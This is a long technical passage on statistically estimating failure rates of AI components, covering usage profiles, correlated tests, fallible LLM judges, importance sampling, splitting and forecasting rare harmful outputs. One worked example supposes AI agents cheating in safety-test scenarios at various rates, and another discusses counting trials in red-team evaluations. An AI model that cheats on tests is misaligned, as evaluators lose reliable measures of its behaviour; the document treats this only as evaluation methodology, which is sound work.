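Estimating what share of real use each kind of input makes up usually takes less work than estimating failure rates, because nobody has to judge whether the component failed. Zhao and colleagues point out that unlabelled records of inputs are enough. Before a product has any users, its developers can use records from earlier applications, simulations and expert estimates. Training data are a poor substitute because developers often collect similar numbers of examples of each class so that the component learns them all.

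The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, most of which will never have enough data for a separate estimate. Wiesbrock therefore starts with an *ontology*, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. For automated trains, it includes tracks, signals, weather and road vehicles. Experts specify how common each property is and how some properties depend on others, for example that it is usually warmer in summer. An algorithm calculates the probability of every combination, and testers can use these probabilities to draw test cases or reweight existing tests. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough models of this kind worked much better than test sets designed to cover combinations of properties.

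Dependencies between conditions can greatly change how often they occur together. If fog is present 2% of the time and twilight 10%, multiplying them gives foggy twilight a share of 0.2%. But if half of all fog occurs at twilight, the true share is 1%, five times as large. In its general form, CUBICS multiplies separate beliefs about weather and time of day, so an assessor has to check that weather and time of day are independent or estimate the combinations directly.

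A safety test may not include an estimate of how often situations like its scenarios arise in real use. Suppose an evaluator runs three AI agents through 25 scenarios of its own choosing, and the agents cheat in 1%, 4% and 60% of runs, respectively. These figures are useful for comparing the agents under the same conditions, but a company's own tasks may seldom resemble the 25 scenarios. If 1% of its tasks did, and the second agent never cheated on the rest, that agent would cheat on about 0.04% of all tasks. If half of them did, it would cheat on about 2%.

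Even the ranking of the agents could change with the mix of scenarios. If every scenario had the same number of runs, the first agent's overall rate of 1% could mean that it cheated in 25% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work mostly resembled that scenario might be better off with an agent with a higher overall rate.

### Situations that nobody listed

A weighted sum covers only the situations on the assessor's list. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate cannot account for conditions that nobody has encountered or thought of. But the assessor can limit how common unlisted situations could be by checking whether each demand in a fresh random sample from use fits the list. If all of 3,000 demands fit, the unlisted share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a test without failures. Unlisted situations would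 then add at most 0.1% to p, even if the component always failed in them. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, this check alone would need about 30,000 demands.

The sample has to be fresh because a list compiled from old records will automatically fit those records. An assessor who has only the old records can use a rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of recorded demands whose situation appears exactly once to estimate the share of future demands that will involve new situations. If 30 of 3,000 recorded demands have a situation that appears only once, about 1% of future demands will probably involve a new situation.

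Neither calculation helps if the categories are too broad. A horse on a motorway fits under "clear, daytime", so the check would show nothing missing even if the detector had never seen a horse. Narrower categories would reveal the gap but leave fewer tests in each one.

### When the use changes

A profile describes use at the time its data were collected. Later, the mix of situations may change, the demands within a situation may become harder, or the component itself may change. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If only the mix has changed, reweighting is enough, provided the tests covered every situation that is now common. Harder demands or a changed component require new tests.

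A change in the mix is also much easier to detect than a change in the failure rate. If the share of fog doubles from 10% to 20%, a single check of about 70 independent demands has an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, with the same chance of detection and risk of false alarm, takes about 90,000 demands, and someone has to judge the outcome of every one. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the profile continuously from incoming data and adding a *change-point detector*, an algorithm for finding when the distribution of a data stream changed. Repeated checks raise the risk of false alarms unless the assessor allows for them, as with repeated looks at test results.

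Old evidence can hide a change for a long time. CUBICS gives every observation in a situation the same weight regardless of age, which Herd and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose a component fails on 1% of its first 10,000 demands and on 5% of the next 1,000. The failure rate over the complete record is then 1.4%, less than a third of the current rate. An assessor who uses only the latest 1,000 demands will notice the change much sooner, but 1,000 demands cannot support a 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 0.3%, even if there are no failures.

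## Tests that influence one another and failures that are misjudged

The bounds so far assume that tests are independent and that the oracle is always right. But a driverless car often drives through the same weather for hours, and a chatbot's answers within one conversation build on the same earlier messages. The oracle for those answers is often another language model, which makes its own mistakes.

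### How much a correlated test is worth

Suppose a tester collects n responses in conversations of m responses each. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two responses from the same conversation. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between conversations, so it is 0 if all conversations are alike and 1 if each one either succeeds throughout or fails throughout. The variance of the observed failure rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent responses. Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

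$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 2,000 responses in conversations of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each conversation, the design effect is 4.8, so the responses give as much information as about 417 independent ones. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so it is 2.2 times as wide. If the conversations are a random sample of real use, the estimated failure rate is still right on average, and ignoring the correlation only makes it seem more precise than it is.

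Longer conversations add little information. If the correlation ρ between responses in the same conversation is 0.2, a single conversation never provides more information than five independent responses, however long it lasts, because its effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for human ratings. A tester with 100 conversations therefore cannot reach the equivalent of 500 independent responses by extending them, but could double the information by collecting another 100.

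Measured correlations vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each of its rules. Models tend to get nearly all of a rule's questions right or nearly all wrong, with a correlation of about 0.9, so the whole benchmark is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widens the 95% margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds that correlation within prompts has practically no effect in data from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, because users there rarely enter the same prompt.

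Standard errors that allow for clustering also need enough clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

### Clean records from clustered tests

If none of the 2,000 responses fails, using 417 instead of 2,000 in the 3/n formula raises the bound from 0.15% to 0.72%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes a variance, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each conversation has its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. With the same correlation of 0.2, it gives a bound of 0.39%. But the same correlation could arise if most conversations never went wrong and responses in the rest failed 20%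 of the time, and then the bound would be 0.61%.

When no test fails, the assessor cannot tell these patterns apart. Nor can the assessor calculate the correlation ρ, because the outcomes do not vary. The assessor has to either take ρ from similar tests that did produce failures or count each conversation as a single test. Counting each conversation as one test requires no assumption about what happens within it, and gives a bound of 3%.

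Published results often omit the information needed for any of these calculations. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one test gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. However, the testers sampled five responses per prompt, and the rate per response is more relevant to users. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

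Independent trials are even easier to miscount when a person attacks a model interactively. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. Zhao therefore advises testers to record where conversations begin and end, the order of the tasks and when the system was reset, since nobody can work out from a total which tests influenced one another.

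### When one task affects the next

The effective sample size treats all pairs of responses in a conversation alike, but a mistake early in a long conversation may mislead the model for several tasks and then lose its influence. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes this changing influence with a *hidden Markov model*. At each task, the conversation is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rates, and it moves between states with fixed probabilities.

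The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a long series of reading questions in one unbroken conversation and a series of programming tasks in another. They fitted their statistical model to the first 70% of each series and checked how well it predicted the rest. Allowing several states improved the predictions for Claude on the reading questions and for GPT-5.2 on the programming tasks, and the team settled on three states for such cases. They conclude that ignoring the order of outcomes may make reliability estimates overconfident. The better predictions do not prove that the conversation's history caused the runs of failures, because neighbouring questions may be similarly hard, for instance when several concern the same passage.

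Whatever its cause, clustering of failures makes clean runs more common at the same average failure rate. A model that fails independently on 1% of tasks completes ten in a row 90.4% of the time. If it instead fails on 10% of tasks in one conversation out of ten and never in the others, the average is still 1%, but 93.5% of ten-task conversations are clean. A clean run is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if failures were independent, and the difference grows with the length of the run.

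### Putting the doubt into the calculation

An assessor seldom knows that tests are dependent, and seldom has grounds to be certain that they are not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, made this doubt one of the assessor's stated beliefs in conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). They use a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It adds one number to the failure probability p, namely the probability λ that a failure follows immediately after another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is

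$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ is 1, the component either passes every test or fails every test, and the chance that it passes them all is 1 − p, however many there are. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 could then pass any number of tests with a probability of 0.9999.

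Their first version needs a complete prior curve for p. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, require only a few beliefs, so we can apply it to the running example. The assessor is 90% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to claim a limit of 1 in 1,000. Let d be the probability that the tests are positively correlated. The worst prior puts all of d on a component that is just over the limit and whose tests are perfectly correlated. With θ, ε and b for the prior confidence, the target and the limit, the guaranteed confidence becomes

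$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta-d)(1-b)^n+d\,(1-b)}$$

The last term in the denominator is new, and it does not shrink as n grows.

| Failure-free demands | No doubt | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 4,000 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 92.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% | 70.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% | 10.8% |

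With a 1% doubt, reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,010 demands instead of 830. With a 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 93%. In both cases confidence then falls towards zero, because even a component that meets the target would probably have failed by the 50,000th demand, while the perfectly correlated one would still have a 99.9% chance of having had no failures.

In 2026, Salako and Muhammad obtained the same rise and fall with a model that treats false alarms and missed dangers separately. The stronger the assessor's prior confidence in independence and in the target, the longer the results stay close to those for independent tests. They attribute the eventual fall to operating conditions that persist. Suppose the driverless car's safety monitor never errs on dry roads but errs in 1% of its decisions on ice, and a tenth of its decisions are on ice. Its failure probability is then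 1 in 1,000. A log of 50,000 decisions covers about 14 hours, and if each day is either dry or icy throughout, nine out of ten such logs will contain no failures. Each of these would give a bound of 6 in 100,000, about one-seventeenth of the true failure probability, and driving longer on the same dry day would lower the bound further.

Salako and Zhao also mention more worrying causes, such as a test generator that never produces the difficult inputs or an oracle that overlooks failures. More tests of the same kind cannot rule these out, so an assessor needs other evidence, for example from spreading tests over many days or planting known failures to see whether the oracle reports them.

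A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise a bound. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 failure-free tests give a 99% bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are known to be independent. A 0.35% doubt about their independence raises the bound to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. The increase is so large because, if the tests are perfectly correlated, the chance of seeing no failures barely falls until the assumed failure probability is large.

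That result is better read as a warning about weak beliefs than as a plausible estimate of the failure rate. Much of the fall in the table above comes from placing the whole 90% exactly at the target. If the assessor can justify a 45% chance that p is at most one in a million, confidence after 50,000 demands with a 1% doubt is 97.7% instead of 37.8%. If the component might be free of faults, as a simple protection system might, confidence in the limit never falls.

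An isolated failure can also increase confidence, because it rules out perfect correlation between tests. A component whose tests were perfectly correlated could not fail once and then succeed thousands of times. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty if enough successes follow, although every further failure greatly increases the number required. But when the failures are isolated and the doubt about positive correlation is at least as large as the prior confidence in the target, guaranteed confidence stays at zero regardless of the test results. They advise assessors to check for this before spending money on testing. Doubt about negative correlation, where successes and failures tend to alternate, makes no noticeable difference to confidence when there are no failures.

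### What a fallible oracle reports

All of this assumes that successes and failures were recorded correctly. Suppose a component fails once in 10,000 demands, and its oracle catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 successes. In a million demands, the oracle flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 successes. The reported failure rate is therefore about 11 in 10,000, and only about one in twelve of the reported failures is real. With the same oracle, even a perfect component would appear to fail about once in 1,000 demands.

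If r is the reported rate, s the share of failures that the oracle catches and f the share of successes that it wrongly flags, then r = ps + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

$$\hat p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

To use this correction, the assessor needs s and f, which usually come from a *calibration set* of outputs that both people and the oracle have judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this approach to language-model judges and gives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty of the calibration set as well as that of the test. With n tests, and calibration sets of $n_s$ real failures and $n_f$ real successes, the variance is approximately

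$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{n_s}+\frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_f}\right]$$

For a rare failure, the last term dominates. With a million automatic tests and 10,000 successes checked by people, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 in 10,000, more than three times the failure rate. To reduce the error due to f to a fifth of the failure rate, people would have to check about three million successes. They could get the same precision without the oracle by judging 250,000 random outputs.

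Having people recheck only the outputs the oracle flags takes much less work. In the example, they would recheck about 1,090 outputs and find 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by 0.9 gives the correct total of 100, and the assessor no longer needs to know f.

Missed failures remain a problem because estimating s requires a calibration set of real failures that resemble those that occur in use. If no output is flagged, the bound becomes 3/(ns), so an oracle that catches half of all failures doubles the bound. Testing will never reveal a kind of failure that the oracle cannot recognise, and if the calibration set also lacks that kind, the estimate of s will be too high.

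### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating s and f separately. People judge a random sample of n outputs, and an automatic judge assesses those as well as a much larger number N. Write H for the human verdict and J for the automatic one, with 1 for a failure. The estimate is the judge's failure rate on the large set plus the average difference between human and judge on the small one:

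$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-J_j)$$

The second term removes the judge's bias on average, even if nobody knows why the judge errs. The variance of the estimate is approximately Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n. Human labels alone would give Var(H)/n, so the method helps when the judge agrees with people often enough that H − J varies less than H.

If a model fails on 10% of tasks, and a judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes, then 500 human labels and 20,000 automatic ones give an estimate as precise as one from about 790 human labels alone. Multiplying the judge's verdicts in both terms of the estimate by a weight chosen to minimise the variance raises the equivalent number of human labels to about 1,100.

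The gain almost disappears when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the judge from the previous example, false flags outnumber failures, so the differences between human and judge have ten times the variance of the human verdicts. The basic method is then worse than discarding the automatic verdicts, and the refined version saves at most 7% of the human labels. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore be nearly useless for estimating a failure rate, because its usefulness depends on how its false-flag rate compares with the failure rate.

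Prediction-powered inference also treats human verdicts as the truth. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of the language models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. If the labellers miss a fifth of all failures, the estimate will converge on four fifths of the true failure rate, and the interval will narrow around that wrong value.

### Bias in language-model judges

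Language models used as judges have known biases. Zhao lists tendencies to favour an answer because of where it appears, how long it is, or whether the judge's own model wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that raw judge scores are biased estimates of accuracy, and that correcting them can also mislead if the correction uses the same error rates for every model tested.

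For example, suppose two models each fail on 10% of tasks, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of each model's successes. It catches 90% of the first model's failures but only 70% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. The judge then reports failure rates of 13.5% and 11.5%. Correcting both with the average catch rate of 80% gives 11.3% and 8.7%, so the correction enlarges the false difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore says that evaluators should justify any calibration shared between models. In its comparison of nearly equal models on mathematics, even a modest remaining bias could put the wrong model ahead.

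Asking the same judge several times helps little, because its verdicts on one answer are correlated. Because of the design effect, ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that evaluators have to measure this correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. A good judge accepts nearly all correct answers and rejects nearly all incorrect ones, so its verdicts look highly correlated in the combined data because it is accurate. In that study, two models that reason by default seemed to repeat their verdicts much more than the others, but the difference disappeared once the calculation separated correct from incorrect answers.

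Using several judges helps only where their errors differ. If they all accept the same confident but wrong explanation, they will agree, and Zhao notes that agreement alone cannot reveal a shared bias. Detecting one requires checked reference cases.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad examine logs that count a safety monitor's failures correctly but don't record whether each one was a false alarm or a missed danger. This omission makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can change the result completely after a single failure.

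In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the total failure probability is at most 1.09 in 10 billion. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a slightly looser limit, and then fails once. The table shows how many further correct decisions would restore 95% confidence. The last column repeats the calculation for the running example, with a claimed limit of 1.2 in 10,000 and a floor of one in a million. Supporting that claim takes about 37,400 correct decisions before the failure.

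| What the assessor knows and believes | Salako and Muhammad's example | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure not recorded | about 10¹⁰ | 9,200 |
| Type recorded, with a floor for each type | about 10¹³ | 239,000 |
| Type recorded, with a floor only for the total | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If the failure was a missed danger but the log doesn't record its type, it is unsurprising for a monitor whose total failure probability is at the target. If the log does record the type, then under the worst prior, a monitor that meets the target makes almost only false alarms. A missed danger is then extremely unlikely from a good monitor, so it counts heavily against the monitor being good. If only the total failure probability has a floor, the prior can even give good monitors zero probability of missing a danger. The observed miss then rules out every such monitor,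 and later successes cannot restore the lost confidence. A single failure of any type has the same effect when the prior confidence rests on the monitor being perfect.

The infinite requirement therefore comes from an omission in the beliefs, and an assessor can avoid it by justifying a floor for each type. The factor of a thousand is harder to dismiss, but it depends on claiming a limit very close to the target. For the looser limit of 1 in 1,000 in the running example, an assessor who has seen one failure needs about 7,660 decisions in total without the type and 8,500 with it. An assessor whose log lacks the type must use the larger number to stay conservative.

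Salako and Muhammad do not model mistakes in the labels. False alarms are the harder kind of failure to label, because analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. If they get this wrong, they can record a correct intervention as a failure or miss a real failure.

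## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

To support a claim that a component fails at most once in a million demands, an assessor needs about three million tests without a failure. Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it. For a standard error that is a fraction ε of the failure probability p, the assessor needs about 1/(pε²) tests, or ten million when p is 1 in 100,000 and ε is 10%. The component passes nearly all of these tests, and each pass adds very little to the estimate. An assessor who knows something about where or how the component fails can reach the same precision with far fewer tests, but the result then depends on that knowledge being right.

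### Testing more often where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* draws test demands from a distribution q that contains more of the risky ones, and then corrects for the change. If demand x has probability π(x) in real use, a failure on x counts π(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

A failure on a demand that is 500 times as common in the tests as in use counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is right on average if the test distribution q gives some probability to every demand on which the component could fail in use.

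Suppose that one in 1,000 of the driverless car's monitoring decisions takes place in heavy snow, and that the monitor fails on 10% of those and never otherwise. Its failure probability is then 1 in 10,000. A tester who takes half the tests from ordinary use and half from snow will see about one failure in every 20 tests. Snow is about 500 times as common in these tests as in ordinary use, so each failure is given a weight of about 1/500. Multiplying 1/20 by 1/500 gives the original failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 1,900 of these tests, compared with a million drawn only from ordinary use.

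Now suppose the monitor also fails on 10% of decisions at tunnel exits, where low sun dazzles its camera, and that tunnel exits account for another one in 1,000 decisions. The true failure probability is then 2 in 10,000, but the tester knows only about the snow.

| Source of the tests | Tests planned for a 10% error | Chance of seeing any tunnel failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 1,000,000 | practically 100% |
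| Half ordinary use, half snow | 1,900 | 9% |
| Snow only | 900 | 0% |

With tests from snow only, the estimate settles at half the true value, and its calculated error shrinks even though the estimate is wrong. With the half-and-half plan, 91% of testers also get about 1 in 10,000. The other 9% usually see one tunnel failure, which counts as 2 and raises the estimate to about 11 in 10,000. The average over many testers is correct, but almost none of them gets an estimate close to the true value.

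The tester can calculate an upper bound on the rate of unknown failures. About 950 of the 1,900 tests came from ordinary use. If none of those failed outside the snow, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate there is about 0.3%, thirty times the estimate. So although importance sampling has measured one known weakness precisely, the rate of failures from unknown weaknesses is still very uncertain.

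A tester who does not know where the failures are can try to find out from a first set of tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this for adaptive cruise control, where a car must brake in time to avoid hitting the one in front. The set of supposedly safe starting positions was based on braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3. A statistical model of the test results placed the failures in a small region near the edge of that set. Some failures lay outside this region, so sampling only inside it would underestimate the failure rate.

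### Learning which inputs a language model gets wrong

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to three small language models. They varied the names and numbers in nine school-level word problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Each model answered a version several times, and the researchers scored only its most frequent answer.

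The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling, 82% of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sweetening drinks, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the recipe's ratio had a 1 for the cups of water. In those cases, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem did not call for.

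The best q would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in use. Every test would then fail and every failure would count p, so a single test would give the answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p, but the *cross-entropy method* approaches it in rounds. It starts by giving all values of a name or number the same probability. In each round, it tests a batch of inputs, calculates the share of failures that contained each value, with each failure weighted by π/q, and moves the sampling probabilities part of the way towards those shares. Kim and colleagues used ten rounds, moving a tenth of the way in each, and then mixed 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution into the result. With at least 10% mixed in, no failure can have a weight above ten.

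For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, sampling from the learned distribution gave as narrow a confidence interval as uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs, but this gain is exceptional. Across the 17 combinations of model and problem that Kim and colleagues report at the largest number of votes, the median gain is 4.6 and the second highest is 17, with 10% of the original distribution mixed in. On the fruit problem, the gain was only 2.8 with eight votes and 1.1 with four. The gain is smaller with fewer votes because voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors, which cluster.

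A tester also could not count on gains this large. For each case, Kim and colleagues report the best result over many batch and sample sizes, and they include only intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should. They could check this because they had calculated the true rate from many stored answers to every input. Someone testing a new model would have to choose the sizes without knowing the true rate.

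In ten of the 27 combinations, the model made no errors once enough of its answers were combined by voting, and Kim and colleagues excluded these from the comparison. These are the most reliable cases, where ordinary testing needs the most tests. The cross-entropy method uses observed failures to adjust its sampling distribution, so a round without failures leaves the distribution unchanged. The paper's title refers to a reliability of 99.999%, but the lowest measured failure rate is 1.7 in 10,000, and the rate in the case with the 156-fold gain is 9.5 in 10,000.

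The estimates distinguish models that would look the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, with 16 votes, the failure rates were 2.5 in 10,000 for gpt-oss-20b, 3.3 for Gemini and 6.1 for Qwen. An ordinary test of 1,000 questions would most likely show no failures for any of them.

### Reaching a crash in stages

Importance sampling suits failures that come from a single bad moment. Driving failures often build up from a series of small errors, as Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, point out. *Splitting* is designed for such cases and treats the rare event as the last in a chain of less rare ones. Before a car hits another, for example, the gap between them must fall below 10 metres, then 5, then 2. If f is the smallest gap during a run and $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K$ are the thresholds, with $L_0$ infinite,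 then

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\left(f < L_k \mid f < L_{k-1}\right)$$

If each of six stages has a probability of 10%, the failure probability is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage and independent results, the standard error is 23% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, instead of 6,000. The savings are smaller in practice because runs copied from the same ancestor resemble one another.

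Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car that changes lanes on a motorway to avoid an obstacle. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Simulate the manoeuvre many times with random sensor errors, and score each run by how close it came to breaking a given traffic rule.
2. Set a threshold that excludes a fixed number of the safest runs, and discard those.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one, up to the moment when the survivor crossed the threshold, and simulate the rest with new random errors.
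4. Repeat with stricter thresholds until runs break the rule. Then multiply the shares that survived each stage by the share of the final runs that break it.

In their experiments, this gave better estimates than ordinary sampling or importance sampling, with fewer simulations.

Earlier, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used splitting on OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. This version makes small random changes to the surviving scenarios instead of restarting them midway. It estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated motorway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a fixed relative precision, the number of runs grows roughly with log(1/p) instead of 1/p, where p is the failure rate, so going from a rate of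 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million about doubles the number of runs instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

The method needs a score that rises or falls as a run approaches failure. According to *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to pricing financial derivatives, every failure must reach the last level of the score for the estimate to be right on average. A score that meets this condition but tracks the danger poorly makes the estimate more variable. Norden and colleagues add that the number of runs and the random changes limit how many kinds of failure their method can find. If none of the first 1,000 runs is heading toward a particular kind of crash, later stages may concentrate on other kinds and never find it.

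Some practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, reported using subset simulation, a form of splitting. They considered the large number of variables in a traffic scenario a key limitation of the method.

### Whether the simulator is faithful

Splitting has to restart or slightly alter the same situation thousands of times, which is practical only in a simulator. The result is a failure rate for simulated driving, and more runs make it more precise without bringing it closer to the rate on the road. Modelling errors can also multiply across stages. If the simulator makes each of six stages 20% less likely than it really is, the estimated failure probability is about a quarter of the true one.

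Real driving provides a rough check on the OpenPilot estimate of one failure per 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues report that the system had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, with no publicly discussed incidents that they knew of. At the estimated rate, it would have failed about 8,000 times over that distance. The human drivers, who have to supervise the system, may have kept the failures from causing incidents, or incidents may have gone unreported. The simulated traffic may also have been harder than real traffic. The estimate alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

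A simulator may leave out the learned component. Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the object detector with a statistical model of its errors, fitted to real sensor data, because, they explain, most simulators cannot produce realistic enough camera or lidar data. The model can account for the detector's poorer performance on distant or partly hidden vehicles, but it cannot be expected to reproduce kinds of error absent from the data. The experiment therefore shows how the car performs despite typical detection errors, but estimating the rate of unusual ones still requires testing the detector itself.

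*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that reproduces the statistical patterns of real traffic, because a set of predefined scenarios cannot give a crash rate. The simulator makes risky interactions more frequent and corrects for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same simulator for a driving test and checks that its traffic produces realistic crash rates and crash types. This is much stronger evidence than realistic-looking images, though it mainly supports the model of the surrounding traffic.

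That driving test also relies on a guess about which manoeuvres by other vehicles are dangerous. It multiplies how often drivers make a manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash, and calculates that chance from a model of human driving. A learned driver may fail in situations that people handle easily. The test would not make those situations more frequent, so it would find such failures about as slowly as ordinary sampling does. It could still find them, as with the tunnel exits in the earlier example, because it mixes the natural frequencies into its sampling.

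### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model may receive billions of queries after release, while its developers test it on thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures at the larger scale without observing a single one. Their method uses the partial randomness of a model's answers. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and developers can estimate it even if the first answer is harmless.

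The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share S(ψ) of queries that score at least that high:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

To forecast the riskiest of n queries, it sets S to 1/n and reads the score off the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6, and the riskiest has 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so a line through these two points multiplies it by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n.

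| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the riskiest query had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the value in the last row would be about 1 in 3,000. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

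They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries for the forecast and 10,000 to 90,000 to check it. The method's forecasts for the riskiest query were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. The method underestimated the risk, which gives developers false confidence, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

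The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can therefore expect most forecasts to be roughly right and some to be far off. The average error fell with larger evaluations, to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 queries.

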